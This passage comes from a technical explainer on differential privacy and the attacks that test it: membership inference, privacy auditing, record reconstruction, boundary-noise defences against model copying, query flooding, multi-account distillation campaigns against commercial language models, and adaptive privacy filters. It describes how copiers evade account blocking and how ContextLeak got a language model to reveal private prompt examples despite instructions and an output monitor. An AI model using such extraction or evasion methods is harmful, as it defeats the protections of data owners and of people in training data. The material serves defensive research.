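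People disagree about whether this is a privacy breach. The statistician Tore Dalenius defined disclosure as any release that lets someone determine a person's value more accurately than they could without it, and the attack meets this definition. Under differential privacy it isn't a breach, since Alice's own record made almost no difference to the result. Cormode accepts that the attack is consistent with the guarantee, but argues that someone who now believes they know a person's secret doesn't care whether that person took part in the survey. Both views are right, but one concerns harm from including a person's record and the other concerns harm from inferences that can be made without it. A hospital that worries about what insurers could infer about non-patients needs some protection other than a smaller ε, such as limits on who may query the data.

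### A federated database that resisted the attack

Laouir and Imine (2024), in *Private Approximate Query over Horizontal Data Federation*, tested the same kind of attack on a system in which several organisations answer questions about their combined data. Each query uses up part of the analyst's total budget. They split a census dataset among four data providers and trained a Naive Bayes classifier to predict an attribute with 100 possible values from three other attributes. They tested total budgets from ε = 1 to ε = 100, divided among the queries by either basic or advanced composition. The classifier was right less than 1% of the time in every case.

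They give three reasons. First, the limited budget leaves very little for each of so many queries. Second, the system estimates its answers from a random sample of the data, which adds error. Third, it sets the noise by smooth sensitivity, a cautious estimate of how much one record could change the answer on data like these, and this noise can swamp small counts even when ε is large.

The budget matters so much partly because the system counts every query against it separately. With 3,101 queries and a total ε of 1, basic composition gives each query an ε of about 0.0003, and plain Laplace noise would need b = 3,101. Cormode's batch needs only b = 3 for the same three attributes and the same total ε, because it accounts for each person appearing in only a few of the counts. Counting each query separately is safe, but it makes the answers about a thousand times noisier, so they would be just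 as useless to an honest analyst who needs the same table of counts.

Laouir and Imine also tested a coalition in which each attacker spends an entire budget on one query and then shares the answer with the others. The classifier was still right less than 1% of the time, even when each member had a budget of 100. The sampling and the smooth sensitivity could explain this, but the limited budget can't, because plain Laplace noise at ε = 100 would change a count by only about 0.01. The result is also suspiciously low, because the most common of 100 values must belong to at least 1% of the people, so always guessing that value would have done better.

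The test therefore shows that this system returned little usable information about small groups, but not that query budgets in general stop such attacks. Individual budgets also don't limit what a coalition learns. For plain noisy counts of this kind, each person would appear in five of the 3,101 queries, so the total ε would be five times one member's budget. For arbitrary questions, the total could be as high as the sum of all the members' budgets.

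### Attackers that practise on simulated data

The composed bound limits the best possible attacker, and real attackers may be much less successful. A common way to infer membership is to practise on shadow models, which Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced in 2017. An attacker who wants to know whether Alice's record is in the hospital's data could collect similar records from elsewhere and train many imitations of the hospital's service, half of them with Alice's record. The attacker then asks all the imitations the same questions, labels each set of answers "in" or "out", trains a classifier to tell them apart, and runs it on the hospital's real answers.

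Liu, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-Optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks*, measured how close such a classifier comes to the limit. They used hourly counts of people tweeting from each of 96 areas of Milan over about 800 hours. They added Laplace noise with an ε of 0.5 per count, simulated many noisy tables with and without a target person, and trained a small neural network on them. Even when the attacker knew the movements of everyone except the target, the network was clearly less accurate than the theory allows.

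To find out why, they compared it with two simple rules. The first adds up the counts for the places and times where the target was present and checks whether the sum is high. The second checks each of those counts separately and goes by how many are high. Summing is the best rule for Gaussian noise, but Laplace noise occasionally produces very large errors, and one of these can distort the sum. Under the second rule, a very large error affects only whether that one count is judged high.

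An attacker who knows everyone else's movements, and whose target appears in 60 of the counts, is right about 91% of the time with the summing rule and about 96% with the voting rule. The composed bound limits accuracy to about 97%. Liu and colleagues inspected the weights of a network trained on 2,000 simulated tables and found that it had learned the summing rule. With 200,000 tables, the network learned the voting rule and matched its accuracy.

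Earlier studies of location data typically trained on only 400 simulated tables, so they probably underestimated the risk. When a service tests itself against one trained classifier, that classifier's success gives only a lower bound on the risk.

### Measuring the leakage

Researchers can turn an attack's success into a lower limit on ε, a method called privacy auditing. They plant a distinctive record, known as a canary, in some runs of the system and leave it out of others, and then count how often an attack can tell the difference. The definition of differential privacy implies that

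ε ≥ ln( (hit rate − δ) / false-alarm rate ),

where the hit rate is the share of runs with the canary that the attack identifies. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), which audits the privacy of whole users rather than single records, combines this with a matching formula for the runs without the canary. It also uses cautious estimates of all the rates, so that luck in a limited number of runs can't inflate the result. If the lower limit is above the ε that a service claims, the claim is wrong.

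The lower bound on ε measured by an attack can fall below the claimed ε for several reasons. After 100 answers, the hospital's ε is 4.4 at δ = 10^-5. The best possible attack with a 10% false-alarm rate catches 39% of the members, which proves only that ε is at least 1.4. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it catches 1.8% of them, which raises the lower bound to 2.9. The gap remains even though the attack is optimal and the stated ε is exact, because that ε reflects very rare events that hardly ever occur in an audit.

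*Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) was the first audit of services that add noise to their answers. It covers four methods in which many voters each choose a label, and the service adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts and returns the label with the highest noisy count. In PATE, the best known of the four, the voters are models trained on separate random parts of the data, much like the hospital's 100 models.

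A single answer leaks so little that an audit needs about 100 million runs per query. Training 200 or 250 models for each run is impractical, so Chadha and colleagues trained some models, estimated how likely each label was to receive a vote, and simulated the remaining runs. They measured each query's privacy loss using Rényi differential privacy and added up the losses, because adding lower bounds on ε for separate answers can overstate the total.

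They compared three attackers. The first added an ordinary record to the data and kept repeating the most revealing question. The second also repeated a question, but planted a record with a wrong label to influence the vote on that question. The third could plant a record but had to ask ordinary questions from a test set.

The leakage depended on how easily one record could change a vote:

- In PATE, the random split made it hard to predict how one record would affect a model's vote, so the two attackers who repeated a question gained the least. The planted record leaked more than the ordinary one.
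- CaPC works like PATE, but the split is fixed because each voter is an organisation with its own data. One record could reliably change its organisation's vote, and both kinds of record leaked about equally.
- In PromptPATE, each voter is a language model with a single private example in its prompt. Changing that example changed the vote so reliably that the leakage came close to the most that was possible for those vote counts.
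- In Private-kNN, the voters are the records most similar to the question. The measured leakage was far below the theoretical bound. On two text datasets it doubled when the attacker could directly choose the numbers that represent a text inside the system, which is more than a real attacker could usually do.

An attacker limited to ordinary questions learned much less in every case, and almost nothing from PATE. The voters agree on most ordinary questions, so one vote rarely matters, and one planted record seldom changes the votes on many different questions. Some services therefore answer a limited number of ordinary questions, train a new model on the noisy answers and let the public query only that model. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, the new model's answers can never reveal more about the records than the noisy answers did.

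Chadha and colleagues calculated the exact loss for the vote counts in their attacks and found that it was lower than the published analysis of PATE had suggested, which explains part of the gap between the audits and the bounds. But the audits can't show that ordinary questions are safe, because a better choice of planted record might influence more votes.

### What newer audits changed

Audits now take less computation. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) presents a method that gets close to the true ε from a single run of the algorithm. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) finds that audits of complicated systems still don't come close to the theoretical bounds, which also makes them poor at finding mistakes in the software.

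Researchers have also begun to audit language models that keep private examples in their prompts. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) replaced one private example with a canary, such as a random string of characters, in half of the runs. They asked the model to give one answer if the canary was in its prompt and another if it wasn't. The answers perfectly distinguished the two cases, even when the model was instructed not to reveal the examples or a second language model checked the output for leaks.

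Choi and colleagues also tested methods that split the examples among several copies of the model and add noise when combining the results. The measured leakage rose with the stated ε. With a single copy, it matched the theoretical value. With more copies, it levelled off well below that value, even without noise, because the canary influenced only one copy. They conclude that a large stated ε may overstate the leakage from such systems. Like Chadha and colleagues' results, this suggests that the design of the vote gives some protection that the formal bound doesn't include, but a service's operator can't guarantee that protection against an attack nobody has tried.

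### How many answers does it take to reconstruct a record?

An attacker may want to learn what a record contains, not just whether it is in the dataset. *On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning* (Mukherjee and Lokam, 2023) proves a minimum number of queries needed to do this. The attacker in the paper knows every other record and tries to estimate the missing one. Each query is a fresh run of the private algorithm, such as one noisy answer from the hospital. Training a model with differential privacy and releasing it counts as one query, however many questions people then ask the model.

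The proof considers the two possible records that differ most, at a distance R. If the attacker can't tell which of them is in the data, the estimate must be far off for at least one. Differential privacy ensures that the output distributions for the two records overlap by at least 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). With n independent answers, the overlap is at least the n-th power of this, so for the harder of the two records the average squared error is at least

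(R²/8) · (2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε))^n.

An attacker therefore needs at least 12 answers to estimate any record to within 1% of R if each answer has ε = 1 and δ = 0, and at least 140 if each has ε = 0.1.

These numbers are minimums, and an attacker can need many more answers. Suppose the missing record has only two possible values and each answer gives the right one with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). An attacker who picks the more frequent value needs 50 to 60 answers at ε = 1 and about 5,500 at ε = 0.1 to reach the same accuracy. Mukherjee and Lokam describe an attack that matches their minimum, but its rule treats the true value differently from the false one, so an attacker would have to know the true value already to use it. A service shouldn't use the minimum to estimate when reconstruction will succeed.

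The contents of a record are often much harder to guess than membership because there are more possibilities. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier limit for membership guesses with uneven starting odds to any secret. In its examples, δ is 10^-5 and the attacker may close at most 5% of the gap between the starting probability of a correct guess and certainty. Under those conditions, ε can be as high as 17.8 for a random nine-digit number, 2.37 for the most predictable name in a collection of company emails, and 0.25 for the most popular numerical password.

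The hospital's total ε reaches about 18 after 1,000 answers. By then an attacker can correctly guess whether Alice's record is in the data 94% of the time. A random nine-digit number in her record would still be fairly safe, but a diagnosis that the attacker already half suspects would not be.

Swanberg and colleagues also compared their limits with a real attack. They planted 100 secrets in the data for GPT-2, a small language model, trained it privately and tried to recover the secrets. At ε = 1 and ε = 100, the attack did about as well as an ideal attacker would against comparable Gaussian noise. At ε = 10, it did much worse, especially for secrets that some people are more likely to have than others. The researchers suspect this is because the attacker sees only the finished model, while the guarantee covers every step of its training.

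## Can noise near the decision boundary stop a model from being copied?

Ordinary differential privacy hides the influence of one training record. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to hide a model's decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different labels. If the hospital answered "yes" for patients with a true score above 0.5 and "no" for everyone else, the boundary would be the set of descriptions that score exactly 0.5, and anyone who knew where it was could reproduce every answer.

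Attackers copying a model from its labels alone often search for the decision boundary directly. In a line search, the attacker takes one patient labelled "yes" and one labelled "no", queries the model about a patient halfway between them, and keeps halving the gap. Ten queries locate where the label changes to within a thousandth of the original distance. Zheng and colleagues therefore add noise only near the boundary, on the assumption that most honest queries fall elsewhere.

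### What the layer does

The owner chooses a width w, and every input closer than w to the boundary belongs to a sensitive zone. Take any two inputs in the zone, with true labels y₁ and y₂ and released labels A₁ and A₂. The service is ε-boundary differentially private if

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A₁, A₂] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A₁, A₂] ≤ e^ε.

At ε = 0.01, an attacker who has seen both released labels should still consider the true labels almost equally likely to agree or differ. The formula does not involve a training set.

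The service handles each query in four steps:

1. If it has seen the input before, it returns the stored answer.
2. Otherwise it computes the true label, then raises and lowers each feature in turn by w and checks whether the label changes. One change is enough to place the input in the zone. With 113 features, this takes up to 226 extra runs of the model.
3. If the input is outside the zone, it returns the true label.
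4. If the input is inside, it flips the label with probability η, stores the result and returns it.

The flip probability is

η = 1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε).

Suppose the service keeps each label with probability p. If the two released labels match, the odds that the true labels also match are (p² + (1 − p)²) / (2p(1 − p)). Setting these odds equal to e^ε and solving for p gives the formula.

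At ε = 0.01, the flip rate η is 0.465. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) cites the same formula but gives 0.48. The difference matters because a learner needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels as it would without noise. For this layer, that factor simplifies to (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is 200 at ε = 0.01. A flip rate of 0.48 would make it 625.

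The same ε also means much less noise in the boundary layer than in ordinary differential privacy. Making each label 0.01-differentially private in the ordinary sense would flip 49.75% of labels, and a learner would need 40,000 times as many labels as it would without noise. When the boundary layer's ε is 0.01, its labels have an ordinary ε of about 0.14.

### Mushrooms and incomes

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on two public datasets. Mushrooms has 8,124 records, and the model predicts whether a mushroom is poisonous. Adult has 48,842 census records, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, which has a flat boundary, and a small neural network. The attacker used line search and knew the type of model and its training settings. All features ran from −1 to 1, the zone was 0.125 wide, and ε was 0.01.

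After about the first 5,000 queries, the layer reduced the share of inputs on which the copy agreed with the victim by up to 12 percentage points. More than 80% of the released labels were still correct after 20,000 queries, except for logistic regression on Adult. If 20% of labels were wrong and the layer flipped 46.5% of the labels in the zone, about 43% of the queries must have fallen there, so the zone is too wide to assume that honest users would seldom enter it.

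Zheng and colleagues also compared the layer with a service that flips labels at random everywhere, tuned so that the copies were equally accurate overall. On Mushrooms with logistic regression, the layer made the copy 5 to 7 points less accurate inside the zone, so it does concentrate the damage there, as intended.

The width of the noisy zone mattered more than the flip rate. Widening the zone from 1/64 to 1/8 reduced the copier's score by up to 12 points. Lowering ε from 0.64 to 0.01, which raises the flip rate from 22% to 46.5%, reduced it by at most 4 points.

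The copies stopped improving after 5,000 to 20,000 queries, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that the layer sets an upper limit on copying, however many queries the attacker sends. The experiment can't establish this. With a factor of 200, 20,000 labels from inside the zone give about as much information as 100 clean ones, which is fewer than the number of weights in a logistic regression on Mushrooms. On a chart that ends at 20,000 queries, a copy that is still learning very slowly would look much the same as one that has stopped.

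### One pair of answers and many answers

The proof covers two answers at a time and assumes that, before seeing them, the attacker thinks the true labels are as likely to agree as to differ. But an attacker who asks about two patients born a day apart already knows that their labels almost certainly agree, and adding noise to the labels can't remove that knowledge.

Zheng and colleagues don't prove a bound on the total privacy loss from k answers, and their guarantee doesn't carry over to that total. Suppose an attacker gets around the cache by querying 1,100 slightly different patients, all in the zone and on the same side of the boundary. Each released label is correct with probability 0.535, so the majority label is correct about 99% of the time. A learning algorithm can also combine labels from patients who are less alike.

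An attacker can also use the noisy zone to locate the boundary. Neighbouring inputs often get different labels inside the zone, but almost always get the same label outside it, where every label is true. The attacker can therefore look for where the disagreement begins on each side. If the model is linear, its boundary runs exactly halfway between those two edges.

Xian and colleagues prove a limit on copying, but for a service that answers every input in the zone with a fair coin flip. The copier then learns nothing from those labels and can't tell the true model from one that gives the opposite label throughout the zone. If 20% of queries fall in the zone, honest users get wrong answers to 10% of their queries, and a copier who picks one of the two models at random is also wrong on 10% of inputs on average. Xian and colleagues present the boundary layer as an example, and they note that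 the boundary layer's published results approach 80% accuracy for both honest users and copiers as the number of queries grows from 1,000 to 20,000.

The theorem doesn't apply to the layer, though. The flip rate reaches one half only at ε = 0. At any larger ε, the true boundary matches the answers better than the rival in the proof does, once there are enough queries. For a linear model, that rival doesn't exist, because it would have to switch labels three times along a line across the zone, and a linear model can switch only once.

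### Flooding the service with duplicates

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, attacked the boundary layer with repeated queries. For a model with n features, the attacker sends each of n + 1 independent inputs r times, averages the answers and solves the resulting equations for the model's weights. The table shows how often the copy agreed with a logistic regression model protected by the layer.

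| Queries | Mushroom | Iris (flowers) | Bank (customers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 62% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 75% | 81% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 88% | 88% |
| 20,000 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) refined the attack by doubling r until the averages were precise enough. Their copies stayed above 80% on all four datasets, close to the result with no defence. They also mention a rate close to 90% with very many queries, which they attribute to the experiments of Zheng and colleagues.

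*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, overstates the evidence when it describes this attack as breaking the layer. Both teams set ε to 1, where the layer flips only 16% of labels and a learner needs just 2.2 times as many labels as it would without the noise. If the layer makes a new random choice for each repeated query, the majority of nine answers is right 99% of the time at this setting. At ε = 0.01, the same accuracy takes about 1,100 answers. Repeated queries also get new random choices only if the service leaves out the cache, and the description of the layer by Yan and colleagues includes the zone and the flips but no cache. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) therefore limits the finding to a layer without caching. Solving equations for the weights also requires numerical scores, which a service that releases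 only labels doesn't provide. The near-duplicate queries above are a better argument against the layer, because they work at any ε and get past the cache.

### Adding more noise as the copier learns more

Yan and colleagues blame the fixed ε and propose to lower it as the attacker learns more. After each answer, a program called Monitor estimates how much of the information in the training data the user has collected. It correlates the query and its answer with the training records, weights the result by the information (entropy) in those records, and subtracts the overlap with the user's earlier queries. If L is the estimate so far and T is the most the owner will accept, the next answer gets

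εᵢ = √(p(T − L)),

where the constant p depends on the total budget. With T = 10 and a total budget of 20/3, ε starts at 1, falls to 0.71 when L is 5 and to 0.32 when L is 9, and reaches zero at the threshold. In the boundary layer, the flip rate would rise from 16% to 21%, 30% and finally 50%. The actual mechanism also recalculates p from the remaining budget after each answer, so ε falls faster than this.

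Monitor detected copying sooner than an older warning tool. On a spam filter with 46 features, the attacker had copied 69.9% of the model after 17 rounds of duplicates, or about 800 queries. Monitor's estimate was 60.7%, and the older tool's was 29.5%. The older tool passed its 60% alarm level only after 36 rounds, when the attacker had copied 89.9% of the model.

With the adaptive noise, flooding attacks produced copies with an accuracy of only 50% to 60%, little better than guessing between two labels. The service's own accuracy was between about 84% and 96%, depending on the settings. These results are hard to reconcile, because if at least 84% of the released labels are correct and the errors are random, a learner needs only about twice as many labels as it would without noise. An attacker who simply trained a model on those labels should therefore do far better than chance. Li and colleagues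 report a similar combination for their own defence, which adds Gaussian noise to both queries and answers. The service's accuracy was about 86%, but the copies agreed with the original model only half the time. Both defences may have stopped the flooding attack while still allowing an attacker to copy the model by ordinary training.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism slows copying but doesn't stop it, and that it works less well on data with many features. Their largest dataset had 112 features. They largely leave it to the design of the service to prevent collusion between users. An attacker can also keep the early answers and discard the later, noisier ones. Because Monitor reads the private records to set the noise, the amount of noise could reveal something about those records.

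### Tests against attackers that learn

The most direct test comes from the layer's inventors, Zheng, Ye and colleagues. *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* extends the layer to models with several classes and tests it against ActiveThief, an attack that trains a neural network on the victim's labels. The victims were image classifiers for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs, and the attacker queried them with unrelated public images. At ε = 0.01 and a width of 1/7, the copy's agreement with the victim fell by only 1.5 points when the attacker chose images at random. When the attacker looked for images near the boundary, agreement fell by 4 points for digits and 2.7 for photographs.

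The layer changed fewer than 10% of the labels in these tests, so the copier trained mostly on correct ones. Zheng and colleagues suspect that shifting one pixel at a time is a poor way to tell whether an image with thousands of values lies in the zone, and suggest measuring distance inside the network instead. That might identify more images in the zone, but it wouldn't change the majority-vote argument.

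They also designed a version with no fixed zone, in which the flip rate falls smoothly with distance from the boundary. With their settings (width 0.125, ε = 0.16), the flip rate is 50% on the boundary, 36% at a distance of 0.125 and 22% at 0.5. On logistic regression, this version lowered the line-search copier's score by up to 4 more points, but they didn't test it against ActiveThief.

In *AlignDP*, Gaikwad (2025) makes the much bolder claim that a differentially private filter can make a language model "un-distillable", meaning that nobody can train a useful copy on its outputs. AlignDP treats outputs as categories. It withholds the individual counts of categories with a frequency below 1% and randomizes the more common ones with an ε of about 1.1 per answer. A central program corrects the totals for the noise and tracks the privacy budget.

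Gaikwad simulated 1,000 users and fields with 20 categories each, without a language model or a trained copy, and measured how well an attacker could rank the common categories by frequency. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.85 after ten queries and 0.99 after 50. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the attacker had recovered almost the whole ranking, although Gaikwad reads the levelling-off at 0.99 as a ceiling imposed by the noise. After 50 queries, the total ε under basic composition was about 55. Copying a language model depends largely on its common behaviour, which AlignDP lets through. The formal bound for rare categories is no stronger, because it limits how often a rare category looks common by chance, not how much an answer reveals.

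A defence has to be tested against more than one copying model. *Caliber* (2026) points out that the same strength of output noise affects copies with different architectures differently, so owners must tune it by hand for each model. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, add that the result depends on how the attacker uses the interface. They warn that a vague threat model can give a false sense of security to companies that rely on such defences for legal compliance.

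### Protecting records and protecting the function

The boundary layer doesn't protect training records. Suppose that including Alice's record moves the boundary slightly, so that some input lies outside the noisy zone with her record and inside it without. The service always answers "yes" to that input if her record is included, but answers "no" 46.5% of the time if it isn't. A single "no" therefore proves that Alice's record is absent, which no finite ε allows.

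Conversely, a guarantee for training records does not protect a model from being copied, because it limits only the difference between a model trained with Alice's record and one trained without it. A copier wants what the two models have in common. If a model generalises well, it has learned patterns that it would also have found in other patients' records, and it can reveal all of them without revealing much about any one patient. In the extreme case, a rule such as "yes if the temperature is above 38°C" depends on no record, so the service can answer exactly with ε = 0, and a copier needs only a few questions to learn the rule.

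Preventing a model from being copied is different from protecting the people in its training data. If the hospital publishes the parameters of a privately trained model, everyone has a perfect copy, but Alice's privacy guarantee doesn't change.

Surveys of defences tend to treat protecting training data and preventing model copying as separate aims. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) lists differential privacy under the security of training data. *DistillGuard* (2026), which evaluates defences against copying language models, leaves out differential privacy, which it treats as a separate measure that an owner can add. A guarantee against copying would have to limit the accuracy of every copy that an attacker could train, as the privacy level in *Model Privacy* does.

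The hospital's original noise, added for privacy, can also randomize labels near the decision boundary. Suppose the hospital adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each score and then releases only "yes" or "no". The label flips half the time for a patient with a true score of 0.5, 16% of the time at 0.6 and 2% at 0.7. The flips cluster around the boundary even though the hospital never checks whether a score is close to it. The released labels keep the privacy guarantee for Alice because applying the cut-off to the noisy score is post-processing. But a copier with enough queries can still find the boundary.

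## How do services count queries and decide when to stop?

The hospital's promise to Alice weakens with each answer it releases, so it has to count its answers and eventually stop. Suppose it decides that nobody should be able to guess with more than 69% accuracy whether her record is in the training data. This limit corresponds to a total μ of 1, which allows 100 answers with noise of 0.1. The count depends heavily on what the hospital treats as an answer and whose questions it includes.

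### What counts as one answer

Each released number adds to the privacy loss, even when one request returns several. If a doctor submits one patient's description and receives risk scores for ten diseases, each with a sensitivity of 0.01 and its own noise, the request has a μ of up to 0.1 × √10, or 0.32, and ten such requests use up the budget.

A single request to a language model can use far more of the privacy budget. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and if it draws on private records, each token can reveal a little more about them. Suppose the hospital replaces its scores with short written assessments, and each token has the same privacy loss as one score did. A reply of 200 tokens then has a μ of 0.1 × √200 = 1.41, which is an ε of about 6.6 at δ = 10^-5. That one reply exceeds the budget, and an attacker who knows how the model behaves with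 and without Alice's record could correctly guess whether her record was used up to 76% of the time.

Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models*, show how a service can spread a budget over a reply. Their method runs a language model on several prompts, each with a different private example, and each run produces a score for every possible next token. The method limits the size of these scores, averages them, and mixes in the scores from a prompt without private data. It then picks the next token at random, favouring tokens with high scores. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. If one private example can change a token's final score by at most Δ, a reply of up to T tokens needs a temperature of

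2Δ√(2T ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The temperature therefore grows with the square root of the reply's length, so at 200 tokens it is 14 times as high as for a single token. With a total ε of 1 and δ = 10^-5, each of the 200 tokens gets an ε of about 0.015, three times what basic composition would allow. The service has to choose T before the reply begins. If the model finishes after 50 tokens, the guarantee is still the one for 200 tokens.

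### Whose questions count

If the hospital gives each account 100 answers, nobody with a single account can guess correctly more than 69% of the time. But people can share answers, and one person can open several accounts. If m accounts with budgets μ₁, …, μₘ pool their answers, and every answer has its own noise, their combined μ is

√(μ₁² + … + μₘ²).

With a budget of 1 per account, m accounts have a combined total of √m. Four accounts together can guess correctly 84% of the time, and 25 accounts 99.4% of the time. If the hospital states only a pure ε for each account, the safe upper bound on the group's total is mε. A cache shared by all accounts stops them from averaging repeated answers, but they can still split different questions among themselves.

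Recent campaigns to copy commercial language models show that an attacker can assemble many accounts. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They also said the companies spread their requests over several providers, hid the source of the requests by using a grey market of resellers known as transfer stations, and used software that switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

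The advisory's summary doesn't say how many accounts were involved, but Anthropic, one of the targeted companies, has published figures. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three of the six companies, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic later accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, so a daily limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped many ordinary customers.

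These figures come from the accusers, and the campaigns aimed to copy the model's abilities, not to find out whose records were in its training data. But the same kind of network of accounts would defeat a privacy budget set separately for each account. If 24,000 accounts each received 100 of the hospital's answers, their combined μ would be about 155.

Services can try to recognise accounts that work together. Anthropic noticed identical patterns of requests, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to share information with other providers, and to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. But the agencies also report that the accused companies test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. Better detection reduces the number of accounts an attacker can use, but it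 doesn't give the hospital a number it can use in a proof.

A guarantee that holds against any group of users needs one budget for everybody, but then a single user can spend all 100 answers in a few minutes and leave none for the doctors. The hospital could compromise by checking the identity of every user and assuming that at most four of them would ever collude. Each user could then have a μ of 0.5, or 25 answers, and any four of them together would stay within a μ of 1. If more than four colluded, their combined μ could exceed 1.

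### Stopping at a moment that nobody chose in advance

The composition theorems for a fixed number of answers let an attacker choose each question after seeing earlier answers. But as Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) point out in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, the theorems require someone to fix the number of answers and the privacy parameters of each one before the first question. Real users may instead keep asking until an answer looks interesting, or request a more precise answer, with a greater privacy loss, after a puzzling one.

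Rogers and colleagues prove that a service can wait until the user stops, count the answers, and put that number into the theorem for basic composition, but not for advanced composition. Basic composition covers every possible outcome, so it doesn't matter when the user stops. Advanced composition leaves out rare outcomes in which the noise happens to point strongly towards the truth. For any fixed number of answers, these outcomes have a probability of at most δ, but a user who watches the answers arrive can wait until the evidence is unusually strong and then stop.

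The same problem arises in experiments. When there is no real effect, a researcher who tests for one after every measurement and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level will wrongly find one in about 37% of experiments with up to 100 measurements.

Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools, the privacy filter and the privacy odometer. With a filter, the service sets a total budget in advance and checks before each answer whether giving it would push the total privacy loss over that budget. With an odometer, the service sets no limit but calculates an upper bound on the privacy loss after every answer. These bounds must all hold at the same time, except with a small probability.

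*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) starts from the simplest filter, which adds up the ε of each answer and stops before the sum exceeds the total allowed. If the hospital used Laplace noise with an ε of 0.1 per answer and allowed a total of 5.3, it could give 53 answers. Rogers and colleagues also found a filter that allows about as many answers as advanced composition, but with larger constants in its bound. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) gives a filter without the larger constants. With it, the hospital could give 100 such answers at the same total ε, with δ = 10^-5.

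The filter uses ρ, which measures each answer's privacy loss in concentrated differential privacy. For Gaussian noise, ρ is μ²/2, and for an answer that satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, it is at most ε²/2. The service adds up the ρ values and refuses any answer that would take the sum above its budget.

The proof is short. Write Z for the total privacy loss so far and R for the sum of the ρ values so far. By the definition of ρ, one more answer multiplies the average of e^((α − 1)Z) by at most e^((α − 1)αρ), for every α > 1, whatever the earlier answers were. The quantity

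e^((α − 1)Z − (α − 1)αR)

therefore starts at 1 and can't grow on average. A gambler can't turn an unfavourable game into a favourable one by choosing when to leave, and for the same reason the average is still at most 1 whenever the user decides to stop. Since the service keeps R within its budget B, the average of e^((α − 1)Z) is at most e^((α − 1)αB) at the end. That is exactly the guarantee of a single answer with ρ = B.

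Suppose the hospital sets a budget of ρ = 0.5, which gives an ε of 5.3 at δ = 10^-5, and lets users choose how much noise they accept. The table shows one sequence of requests.

| Answers | Noise | ρ per answer | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| 41–50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 51–130 | 0.2 | 0.00125 | 0.50 |

The guarantee holds even if the user asked for the ten precise answers because something in the first 40 looked odd, then accepted rougher ones to make the budget last. The hospital refuses request 131 at any noise level. The refusal reveals nothing about the records, because the running total depends only on noise levels the user already knows.

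The ε of 5.3 is a little too high, as it was for a fixed number of answers. Whitehouse and colleagues note that other researchers have proved a filter valid for purely Gaussian noise. This filter limits the sum of the μ² values, which is 1 for the hospital, so the same 130 answers have an ε of 4.4. It is harder to build such a filter for services that track the entire distribution of the privacy loss. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) examines when such a filter is valid and describes accounting with Rényi differential privacy as the current state of the art. It also tests a shortcut that treats the distribution of the total loss as a bell curve, and finds that it underestimates the loss in realistic settings for private training.

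A filter's guarantee describes the whole budget. A user who stops after ten answers has used a fifth of what 50 would cost, but the hospital can only promise an ε of 5.3. To say more, it needs an odometer. The quantity in the proof gives one, because a positive quantity that starts at 1 and can't grow on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. So, except with probability δ, the privacy loss stays below

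αR + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

after every answer. The hospital has to choose α in advance. If it chooses the best value for 100 answers, which is about 5.8, the odometer shows 5.3 after 100 answers, the same as the filter. After ten answers it shows 2.7, although a hospital that had planned for ten from the start could have promised 1.6. After 1,000 answers it shows 31, compared with 20.

Whitehouse and colleagues also construct odometers that are nearly as tight as advanced composition at every point instead of only one. Rogers and colleagues prove that in some cases no odometer can match a filter, although the gap is small. Their odometer is worse than advanced composition by a factor of at most √(log log n) for a database of n people, which is below 2 even for a billion people if the logarithms are natural.

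### Conversations that overlap

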